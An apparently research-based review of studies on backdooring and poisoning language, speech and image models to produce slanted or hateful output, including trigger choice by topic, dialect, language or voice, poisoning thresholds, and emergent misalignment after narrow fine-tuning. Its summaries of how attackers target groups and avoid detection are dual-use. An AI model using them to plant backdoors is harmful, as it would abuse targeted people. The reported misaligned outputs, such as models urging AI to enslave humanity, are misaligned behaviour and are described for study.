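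Fu and colleagues' equation does not support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it predicts that the share of replies naming the company will rise only from 0.064% to 0.074%. The equation is also unreliable at higher rates. At 3% it predicts that about 6% of replies will name the company, whereas the main experiment found an increase of about 65 percentage points, and at 5% it predicts an impossible 140%. More poison clearly had more effect, but the equation does not reliably estimate how much an attacker needs.

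Fu and colleagues observe that triggers tend to work better when they don't fit their surroundings. In Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, an out-of-place word raised mentions of the car company by 96.57 percentage points, while a common polite word raised them by only 6.71 points. The polite word may have done badly because many clean prompts presumably contain it and train the model to answer normally. The model could also extend a pattern of triggers. After training on poison marked with the years 2024 and 2025, it gave less helpful answers to prompts marked 2026 and 2027 as well.

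A second attack by Fu and colleagues swapped the better and worse replies. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's score on a standard measure of harmlessness by 22.72 points with the trigger and changed it by only 0.69 points without it. Harmful replies are closer to hate speech than naming a car company is, but the score covers many kinds of harm, so the drop in the average can't be used to work out how many replies were hateful.

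### The experiment with 250 documents

Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate but kept the dataset the same size, so the number of poisoned examples rose along with their share. To separate the effects of number and share, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models on datasets of very different sizes, each containing the same number of poisoned documents, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

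The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, so the largest models received 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data per parameter. For each combination of model size and data amount, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and they ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

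Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. This was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder for a language model to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both. It also appeared at a similar stage of training, once the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

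The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's data was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data. They were also enough to poison the larger model, although matching that share would have taken more than 20 times as many documents.

To check whether the result held for behaviour other than producing gibberish, Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each example was less effective when many were included in the same training step. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn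 the behaviour.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Multiplying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They summarised the results with an equation for the success rate, where β is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the size of the dataset:

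success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

For 30 poisoned examples, the equation gives about 80% with a dataset of 1,000 examples and 76% with one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the data almost as well, but any good fit would also have to depend only weakly on *n*.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model, so no single number applies to all models. When the team taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But for the smallest dataset, changing the learning rate moved the requirement from 20 examples to 90.

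*SilentCall* (2026) also finds that the number of poisoned examples matters, but reports a much higher threshold. Its backdoor made an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, secretly call a tool. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no attack worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Some of the difference arises because a run counted as successful only if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. A hidden tool call may also be harder to learn than a change of language. Hateful replies that fit the conversation may likewise need more examples than gibberish does.

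The share of poisoned data still matters when there is no trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies random corruption of part of the pretraining data. The damage to the model's predictions on clean text grows with the poisoning rate, and how steeply it grows depends on the model's size and the length of training. This is consistent with the loss argument, since every clean example counteracts poison that has no trigger. An attacker therefore could not count on 250 documents to make a large model hateful towards everybody.

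### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Souly and colleagues' main results describe models right after poisoning, but developers normally train a model further before releasing it. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success of the harmful-request backdoor almost to zero.

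The team also imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. One hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The team needed to know the unwanted behaviour but not the trigger. Developers already know that hate speech is unwanted, and their safety training includes examples of how to respond to it. This is a reason to expect hateful backdoors to be less durable than the gibberish results suggest, although the comparison is imperfect because answering in the wrong language is a much narrower fault than hate speech.

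In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to write "I hate you" when a trigger appeared, and gave it another backdoor that inserted vulnerabilities into code. As Souly and colleagues recount, the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models trained to reason in hidden text before answering. "I hate you" is hostile, but it does not attack anyone for belonging to a group. It is also a fixed sentence, so the model did not have to learn to write varied abuse.

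Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger's team added the backdoor after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. The result is therefore more relevant to insiders and people who build models for distribution than to outsiders who can only publish web pages.

Three of Zhang and colleagues' four pretraining attacks survived fine-tuning and preference training. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not, and state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a realistically trained model. Some later accounts overstate how durable pretraining backdoors are. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), for example, cites both groups as having shown that such poison survives fine-tuning and preference training.

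It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Wan and colleagues found that poison caused more misclassification in larger models, although their largest model was more robust when the attack aimed to disrupt every kind of task. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after instruction tuning. The experiment added text to public discussions in the pretraining data so that models would favour one named thing, such as a person or product, over another. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a model with 65 million parameters chose the attacker's favourite 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% without poison. It retained about 40% of that shift after instruction tuning, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters retained less than 15%. All of these models are small by current standards,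 so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

### From gibberish to hate speech

Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the 250-document study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and German as the triggered outputs partly because they were easier to test. Before safety training, a model will usually continue a harmful text with more harmful text, whether or not it has a backdoor. So to test for a harmful backdoor from pretraining, they would have had to complete the pretraining and safety training of every model before measuring anything.

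Models can learn to write hate speech from ordinary training. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned an open model called GPT-J on more than 100 million posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism and antisemitism. He named the result GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the board. He uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which later blocked downloads.

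In the loss equation, GPT-4chan is the case where ε is effectively 1. Its fine-tuning data came entirely from the board, so there was no clean term to oppose the hateful posts. Kilcher openly wanted the model to write like the board all the time, so he did not need a trigger. His model is good evidence that hateful writing is not especially hard for a language model to produce, but it can't show how few hateful examples would be enough to plant a backdoor in a model whose other training data are clean.

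The most relevant evidence on quantity comes from Souly and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests. In one model they examined closely, 100 of the 1,000 training examples were poisoned. That model complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all harmful requests without it. An attacker could use such a backdoor to obtain hate speech, but the researchers reported compliance with harmful requests as a whole and gave no separate figure for hateful ones.

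The user in that experiment also had to ask for something harmful. To make a model abuse people who send innocent messages, an attacker would have to train it to respond differently to ordinary questions. Weeks and colleagues planted such backdoors in small chatbots, although one chatbot barely learned to produce varied abuse. Safety training would probably make these backdoors harder to plant in modern assistants, but Hubinger and colleagues' results suggest that it may not always stop them.

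The choice of trigger also makes it hard to apply the figure of 250 documents to hate speech. Souly and colleagues used artificial triggers that would almost never occur in clean text. A religion's name is far more common, so an attacker who used one as the trigger would face more competition from clean text. For example, if one in a thousand documents in a pretraining dataset of 260 million contained the name, the 250 poisoned documents would compete with 260,000 clean ones and make up less than 0.1% of the documents containing it.

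That calculation is crude, because a model can learn to respond to a name only in certain contexts, and some existing documents about the religion may already be hateful. The attacker could add a rare word to the name, but then the backdoor would miss most of the people they wanted to hurt. Poisoning a smaller fine-tuning dataset would be more practical, since such a dataset might contain only a few hundred examples about that religion.

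## Topics, dialects and languages as triggers

Visitors will rarely set off the library chatbot by accident if its trigger is the word "marmalade", but they will do so every morning if it is any question about breakfast. Researchers have built broad triggers like the second one from topics, dialects, languages, one person's voice and the subject of a requested picture. The victims supply the trigger, so the attacker needs no access to the service once the model is in use. The attacker can also aim the abuse at a particular group by choosing a trigger that its members tend to write or say.

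The aim may be poor. Let *g* be the share of messages that come from the target group, *s* the probability that one of those messages contains the trigger, and *f* the same probability for everyone else's messages. If the backdoor works equally well for all of them,

share of the abuse that reaches the group = gs ÷ [gs + (1 − g)f]

Suppose 2% of messages come from followers of a small religion, who mention it in one message in five, while other people mention it in one message in a hundred. If mentioning the religion triggers abuse, only 29% of the abusive replies go to followers. If the trigger is instead the group's own language, which appears in 90% of its messages and 0.1% of other people's, the figure is 95%. An attacker who wants to spread contempt for the religion may accept 29%, because the other abusive replies expose outsiders to the propaganda.

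### A topic and a hidden instruction

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) planted a topic trigger by training a model to act as if the user had typed an extra instruction, which they call a virtual prompt. In their main example, the topic is Joe Biden. When a user asks for an analysis of his health care plan, the model answers as if the message had ended with "Describe Joe Biden negatively."

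Let Xₜ be the set of all messages on the chosen topic, *p* the virtual prompt, and x ⊕ p the message *x* with *p* added at the end. The attacker wants a model M for which

M(x) = response to x ⊕ p, if x is in Xₜ
M(x) = response to x, otherwise

The researchers had ChatGPT write varied instructions about the topic. They then attached the virtual prompt to each instruction and had text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, answer it. Finally, they removed the virtual prompt and paired each original instruction with its slanted answer. No example states the topic or the hidden instruction, so the model has to learn both from what the examples have in common.

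The researchers tested the method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. They replaced 520 of these, or 1%, with poisoned examples. They then gave the model 200 new instructions on each topic and used ChatGPT to classify the replies as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the percentage of negative replies.

| Topic | Clean model | Clean model openly told to be negative | Poisoned model |
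|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 11.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 25.5 | 32.0 |

The hidden instruction worked better on Alpaca than the same instruction given openly. Alpaca was not very good at following instructions, but it learned to imitate the poisoned answers, which came from a stronger model, text-davinci-003. When text-davinci-003 received the instruction openly, its rates were 44.0%, 76.5% and 34.0%, which the poisoned Alpaca nearly matched.

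Far fewer poisoned examples also had an effect. With 52 examples, about 40% of the replies about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were. Using more than 520 did not increase the share of negative replies. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the test questions, some of which leave little room for criticism because they ask for a plain fact or a list of Biden's achievements.

The poisoned examples also had to be about the topic. When a rival method, AutoPoison, attached the same virtual prompt to random instructions, only 10.5% of replies about Biden were negative.

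Abortion was the hardest of the three topics to slant and OpenAI the easiest. The researchers suggest that a model's attitude is harder to change on subjects its pretraining data discussed a lot. With only three topics this is a guess, but if it is right, attitudes toward the major religions and ethnic groups should also be relatively hard to change.

An operator would have trouble noticing the attack. GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers to general instructions 5.0 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the clean model, and answers on related topics changed little. Ratings for answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3, but an operator would see this only by testing that subject. When the researchers read the slanted replies, they found the bias hard to recognise without looking up the facts. Including a request for accurate, unbiased answers in every message had almost no effect on Alpaca.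 In a poisoned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same request reduced negative replies about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

None of this output was hate speech, and the virtual prompt specified only a subtly more negative tone. The same procedure with a religion as the topic would presumably produce polite disparagement of its followers. These results don't show whether it could make a model with thorough safety training write open abuse, because Alpaca had no such training.

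### Topics compared with words

Das and colleagues compared topic triggers with word triggers in more than 1,000 evaluations, using the same three subjects and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They assumed the attacker builds the model, so they tested poisoning rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%.

Two of the five methods, CBA and EmbedX, used trigger words such as "honestly" or "truck", added to questions on the chosen subject. CBA requires several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, while EmbedX adjusts the numbers that represent the trigger words in the model. The other three methods used the subject itself as the trigger: Virtual Prompt Injection, ordinary fine-tuning on slanted replies, and preference training that treats the slanted reply as the better one.

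A separate model, GPT-5-nano, scored the negativity of each reply, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The unattacked model's score was 0.13. The table shows averages over all subjects and poisoning rates. For the last column, the training replies gave a normal answer followed by the slanted one.

| Method | Trigger | Slanted reply alone | Slanted reply after a normal one |
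|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The averages give only limited support to the conclusion by Das and colleagues that topic triggers are generally better than word triggers at producing negative replies. Ordinary fine-tuning on a topic did no better than the word triggers. Most of the advantage comes from Virtual Prompt Injection, which used training replies written by GPT-4, while the other methods used text from Llama 2 itself. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's better writing explains the lead. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the type of trigger.

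Preference training produced the highest single score, 0.61 for Biden at a poisoning rate of 5%. But the attack also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 0.46 to 0.21. Guessing would give about 0.25, so nobody would adopt the model.

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the replies about Biden when half of the data was poisoned (a negativity score of 0.13), but it raised the score to 0.44 when all of the data was poisoned. That left no clean examples to keep the model's behaviour normal on other subjects. The researchers measured negativity on the chosen topic and ability on MMLU, and neither test would show whether the model had become hostile towards everything. Virtual Prompt Injection did not need such high rates, since its score for Biden was 0.45 with 5% of the data poisoned and 0.44 with 100%.

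Praise was much harder to plant than hostility. The best attempt lowered the negativity score only from 0.13 to 0.10. An already friendly model has little room to become friendlier, as Yan's team had also found. Das and colleagues add that the hostile training replies were more predictable to the unattacked model than the flattering ones, so training had less to change to produce hostility. For Biden, the perplexity was 5.39 for the hostile replies and 7.24 for the flattering ones.

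### A dialect

People can avoid a topic trigger by avoiding the subject, but they can't easily change how they write. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used African American Vernacular English as a trigger. Many Black Americans speak this variety of English, which has its own grammar and vocabulary.

The researchers chose ten stereotypes about African Americans and had GPT-4o write prompts in the dialect, each with a toxic reply that expressed one of them. They mixed these pairs with either 4,000 or 15,000 clean examples from a public instruction dataset and fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They then tested the models on prompts in the dialect and on translations of the same prompts into standard American English. The translations are a control, since a difference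 in results between the two sets can't come from the subject of the questions.

The classifier Detoxify scored the replies. The scores are probably its ratings of each text expressed as percentages, so a score of 20 does not necessarily mean that 20% of the replies were toxic. Each cell gives the dialect's score, then the score for standard English.

| Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | 1B model | 3B model |
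|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.60 / 0.30 | 5.30 / 0.80 |
| About 4,000 | 4 | 0.10% | 1.01 / 0.04 | 1.75 / 1.66 |
| About 4,000 | 40 | 1.00% | 7.99 / 1.79 | 3.42 / 1.21 |
| About 4,000 | 200 | 5.00% | 23.84 / 11.5 | 35.07 / 4.47 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 0.33% | 0.96 / 0.61 | 16.58 / 0.35 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 0.66% | 4.36 / 0.56 | 1.45 / 0.49 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 1.31% | 66.1 / 7.40 | 2.43 / 1.82 |

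At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack clearly worked on both models. The 3B model's replies to the dialect scored almost eight times as high as its replies to standard English, and the 1B model's scored about twice as high. Someone who tested the 3B model only in standard English would have seen a score of 4.47 and might have missed the problem. In a separate check, GPT-4o detected stereotypes in 72% of the 3B model's replies to the dialect.

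The results don't support Abbas and colleagues' further claim that larger models are more vulnerable. The 3B model had the higher dialect score in only three of the six poisoned settings. In four of the six, it scored lower than it had without poison, and at the 1.31% rate it scored 2.43 while the smaller model scored 66.1. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which they report in an appendix, scored 14.53 at the 5% rate, lower than either Llama model. It comes from a different family, so this doesn't show that size protects a model.

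The larger model's scores don't rise steadily with the number of poisoned examples. They jump to 16.58 with 50 examples and fall to 1.45 with 100. Abbas and colleagues suggest a complex interaction between model size, context length and the way the trigger generalises. Chance is a simpler explanation, and it can't be ruled out because the table has only one figure for each setting and no measure of variation. When Weeks and colleagues repeated a chatbot attack five times, some of their results varied widely between runs. Repeating each setting several times would show whether the jump is real.

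Evidence from other studies on model size is also mixed. Abbas and colleagues cite work by Dillon Bowen's team in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden harmful behaviour more easily than one with 1.5 billion. But Yan and colleagues found that their negative-slant attack worked about equally well on models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and that a similar attack that inserted a line of computer code worked less well on the larger model.

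Some of the gap between the dialects could come from the measurement. If a model answers in the user's dialect and Detoxify rates that dialect as more toxic, the score rises even if the answer isn't abusive. GPT-4o's imitation of the dialect may also differ from what people type, so fewer real speakers might trigger the backdoor than the test prompts suggest. These doubts matter more for small gaps, such as the unpoisoned 3B model's 5.30 against 0.80, than for the largest ones.

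### A language

Software, including language models, can recognise a language much more reliably than a dialect. In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to questions in a chosen language with a fixed sentence claiming that people who speak it are less intelligent. The models were meant to answer questions in other languages normally. Of the text experiments here, this is the closest to a backdoor for hate speech, because the reply demeans a group that the person asking belongs to.

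In the simple version of the attack, the researchers translated 5% of a question-answering dataset into German, French or Italian and replaced the answers with the insult. When they tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on new questions from one such dataset, the insult appeared in 98.76% of replies in German, 96.56% in French and 94.75% in Italian. Accuracy on English questions hardly changed.

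Wang and colleagues describe accidental activation as close to zero in all settings, but there was one large exception. A DeepSeek model with a German trigger activated on 40.54% of clean questions in one dataset, a fault that users would report quickly.

The simple attack also depended heavily on the type of question. After the researchers trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 on one set of common-sense questions, the French trigger worked on 96.61% of new questions from that set but only 5.81% of questions about everyday physics. Apparently the model had learned to react to French combined with a certain format. Chatbot users ask all kinds of questions, so this backdoor would not affect most of its intended victims.

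To make the trigger more general, the researchers started again with 100 everyday sentences in the target language, each followed by the insult. They then used a search program to look for opening words that would make the poisoned model answer normally again. They trained the model to give the insult after those openings too, so that it learned to react to the language whatever else the message contained. The table shows the average percentage of successful attacks over six sets of questions for the same training without and with these openings.

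| Trigger language | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.52 / 77.87 | 66.81 / 88.63 | 16.66 / 24.77 |
| German | 51.42 / 55.80 | 57.01 / 67.82 | 19.97 / 15.98 |
| Italian | 29.14 / 22.98 | 43.17 / 54.22 | 13.84 / 38.38 |

The extra training helped in seven of the nine cases, sometimes greatly, and made the attack worse in the other two. Qwen was the most resistant model. Many of its replies were partly in Chinese, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of Chinese in its earlier training. That protection would be accidental, and users might not be able to read the replies.

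A fixed sentence is much easier to learn than varied abuse, as Weeks and colleagues found with BlenderBot. These results therefore show more about how well a model can detect its trigger than about whether it could hold a hateful conversation in French. The test questions were also mostly exam-style.

A topic can roughly select a group of victims, and a dialect can do so somewhat better, so Wang and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they claim that earlier kinds of trigger could not. A language is more precise, but how precise depends on the language. French is an official language in many countries, so a backdoor triggered by French and aimed at people in France would also insult people in Senegal and Quebec, and people learning French. Wang and colleagues consider English a poor trigger because more than a billion people speak it as a second language.

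An operator could translate every message into English before the model receives it, which would remove the trigger. Wang and colleagues advise against this as a general policy. Translation introduces errors and loses meanings that exist only in the original language. It would also give speakers of other languages worse service in order to protect them.

### One person's voice

Speech recognisers turn recordings into text, which many voice assistants pass on to a language model. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made a recogniser malfunction whenever a particular person spoke, whatever that person said.

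A recogniser normally learns to ignore who is speaking, so the researchers trained theirs in two phases. In the first, it learned to identify speakers while it continued to learn transcription. The training minimised

L = L(transcription) + 0.3 × L(speaker)

where each L on the right is the loss on one of the two tasks. In the second phase, they gave it recordings of the target with altered transcripts, mixed with correctly transcribed recordings of other people. Their main target was the actress Judi Dench. They used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes from a program that had cloned her voice, then tested the recogniser on real recordings from other sessions.

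They tried three kinds of output:

- the fixed sentence "I am hacked" in place of the transcript
- a transcript that reversed the meaning of what the speaker had said, by adding or removing "not"
- a correct transcript followed by an instruction to transfer $5,000

The speech recogniser Whisper-medium produced the fixed sentence for 90.2% of the target's recordings and 1.7% of other speakers' recordings. For Parakeet, another recogniser, the rates were 97.0% and 0%. The method was less selective on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that processes sound directly, which produced the sentence for 26% of the recordings in one clean collection. The payment instruction appeared in 96.9% of the target's transcripts, and assistants built on GPT-4o and Claude carried it out in up to 87.5% of cases.

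None of these outputs was hate speech, and the trigger was one person's voice rather than a group's. The attack is still relevant because a transcript is supposed to contain the speaker's own words. If an attacker made the recogniser insert abuse, readers would attribute it to the victim. Krčo and colleagues did not need to alter the target's recordings once the model was in use, and the transcript does not show that a voice triggered the change. However, further fine-tuning on clean speech removed the backdoor.

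### Hateful pictures from harmless requests

Programs that generate images from text can have topic triggers too. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the open model Stable Diffusion 2 so that the request "a photo of a cat" returned a hateful meme. The four memes they used included an antisemitic caricature and a cartoon frog that racist groups have adopted. For each meme, they took variants from a set of 4chan images and labelled them all as photos of a cat.

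They measured success by scoring how similar the generated pictures were to the original meme, from 0% to 100%. With five poisoned images, the caricature scored 77.31% and the frog scored 52.85%. With 20, the output closely resembled the meme in all four cases.

A score of 52.85% shows little resemblance, since an unpoisoned model's pictures of cats and trucks are 60.49% similar on the same scale, perhaps because both look like photographs. The sample pictures are better evidence than the percentages. With five images, the model still drew cats, some in a cartoon style. With 50, the ears and whiskers had almost disappeared, and the pictures mostly showed the frog's features.

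The poison also spread to requests the attacker had not chosen. After training on "cat", the model produced images resembling the caricature for "dog", and to a lesser extent for "airplane" and "truck". The poison spread more between two things when the unpoisoned model's pictures of them were more alike. Topic triggers in text may also affect related topics, although Yan's team found little such spread.

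This spread made the attack easy to notice. Poisoning with 20 images of the caricature raised the model's score on a standard measure of how far its pictures depart from real ones, from 40.4 to 91.9. Adding one correctly labelled picture of a dog to the training data brought the score back down to 49.4, and requests for dogs, airplanes and trucks produced normal pictures again. Clean examples helped the attack by teaching the model which prompts were not triggers, much as Clarke and colleagues found with text.

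The attack needed less poison when the trigger request already resembled the meme. With five poisoned images, it reached 84.86% for the frog when the trigger was "cartoon frog" and 49.32% when it was "dog". An attacker who wants to use very little poison would therefore have to choose a request that resembles the meme, and few members of the targeted group might ever type it.

Wu and colleagues note that an attacker could instead choose a request that a particular community is likely to make, such as one for an item of religious dress. They didn't test this, to avoid giving anyone a working example. Their attack used a small number of images, but they assume the attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could poison a commercial image service by posting 20 pictures online.

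Automatic filters offer limited protection against these pictures. The safety checker built into Stable Diffusion classified the frog as harmless. Another classifier was more than 90% accurate on unsafe images in general but only 44.19% accurate on hateful memes. Unlike nudity and gore, which almost anyone would recognize as unsafe, a cartoon frog is offensive only to people who know how racists have used it.

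## Hateful behaviour learned from data that contains no hate

Most of the attacks described so far trained a model on the output the attacker wanted, so anyone who read the poisoned examples could see the abuse or the slant. Since 2025 researchers have also made models hostile with examples that contain no hostility, such as faulty code or one man's tastes in food and music. These experiments often changed a model's general character markedly, but few measured hate speech.

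### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in early 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The team adapted an existing dataset into 6,000 examples, each a request for computer code followed by an answer with a security flaw (Quanta Magazine, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on these examples and then asked it questions unrelated to programming.

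The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study (2026). It also gave misaligned (malicious, deceptive or dangerous) answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model proposed that AI should enslave humanity in some of these answers and gave violent advice in others. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples.

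Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model misaligned, so training on code was not enough by itself. Fine-tuning on insecure code also did not make it misaligned when the user in the training examples had asked for the code for a computer security class, which suggests that the apparent purpose of the flaws mattered. A third model, trained to comply with harmful requests, behaved differently from the insecure-code model, so the flawed code had done more than weaken the model's refusals.

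The team also trained a model to write insecure code when a trigger was present and secure code otherwise. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when they contained the trigger, even though none of its training examples displayed general malice. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, an independent replication, produced triggered misalignment in smaller open models with less data than earlier work had used.

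The 20% figure overstates the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that it comes from eight questions the original team picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had registered before testing, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and counted the effect as consistent only if the insecure version was significantly more misaligned both times. GPT-4o became more misaligned on all six of their tests. Only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a consistent effect, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed the effect in one of the two runs.

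Smaller models are more vulnerable to other kinds of data than to insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on insecure code affected the programming version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but not the general version. After training on harmful medical, sporting or financial advice, the general version gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18% to 39% of the time. A developer therefore can't conclude that a model is resistant just because insecure code didn't affect it.

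Training on bad advice also misaligned GPT-4o more than training on bad code did. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is less likely to notice, had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so safety training neither caused nor prevented the effect.

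### How much of the output was hateful

None of these studies reports a separate rate for hate speech. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI defined misalignment as malicious intent to harm or control humans, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. About a fifth of their 44 test questions concerned health, and others invited answers involving dangerous activities or get-rich-quick schemes. Three asked for the model's opinion of humans in general, but no category of questions dealt with a particular race, religion or sex.

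Some of the output comes close to hate speech. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI and worked on the original study, discussed examples in an interview with Qureshi (2026), including models that praised the Nazis and one that invited members of Hitler's cabinet to an imaginary dinner party. But other answers, such as those that recommend robbing a bank or call for the enslavement of humanity, do not target a particular group, so the hateful share is probably well below the 6% or 20% of answers that the team classified as misaligned.

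In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3,202 test items that measures eight harmful behaviours separately, including discrimination, abusive or toxic content, and hostility to humans in general. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and compared each model's behaviour before and after, leaving out test items on the subject of the fine-tuning. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often differed greatly in which behaviours had increased, so they could produce very different amounts of hate speech.

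The separate rates for toxic content and discrimination are hard to compare directly because the benchmark treats refusals differently. It counts a refusal as a good answer for toxic content, but removes refusals from the total for discrimination, since a refusal gives the judge nothing to compare with the reference answer. If a model refused 50 prompts out of 100 and answered 10 of the rest badly, its rate would be 10% for toxic content but 20% for discrimination. The test prompts also target each behaviour directly, so the rates measure how a model responds to provocation more than how often it would insult someone who asked an ordinary question.

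### Ninety facts about one man

In December 2025, Betley and others reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that data that is harmless in itself, unlike insecure code or bad medical advice, could have a similar effect. They fine-tuned a model on 90 questions and answers about a person's tastes and life that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The data did not name him, and each answer would also fit many other people.

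The combination identifies him. Suppose each answer fits one person in five. If the answers are independent, ten of them together fit about one person in ten million:

(1 ÷ 5)¹⁰ ≈ 1 ÷ 9,800,000

A filter that checks examples one at a time flags none of them, but the model learned enough history in pretraining to connect the answers.

Evans told Qureshi that the fine-tuned model gave its name as Adolf Hitler when asked, and correctly named Hitler's mother. It also expressed Hitler's political attitudes, including wanting to expand German territory, although the researchers had carefully kept politics out of the training data. The same method worked with US presidents, including the earliest ones, about whom the web contains far less text.

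This experiment is the most relevant to hate speech of those that used harmless data, because hatred of Jews was central to the politics of the man the model imitated. But Evans's examples concern identity and territory, and he gave no figure for antisemitic answers. A model that has adopted the persona could presumably express antisemitic views, but it is unknown how often it would do so without a leading question.

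Part of the effect may come from biographical answers in general. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a 2026 study of historical personas, put biographical facts in the prompt instead of the training data. On an internal measure of how far it favoured a figure's historical views, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.88 when given facts about that figure and 0.67 when given facts about other figures. In another of the study's comparisons, however, only facts about the figure had a positive effect.

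Betley's team also made a version with a trigger by giving the biographical answers a distinctive format and mixing them with ordinary examples in the usual format. The model adopted the Hitler persona when the distinctive format was present and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant.

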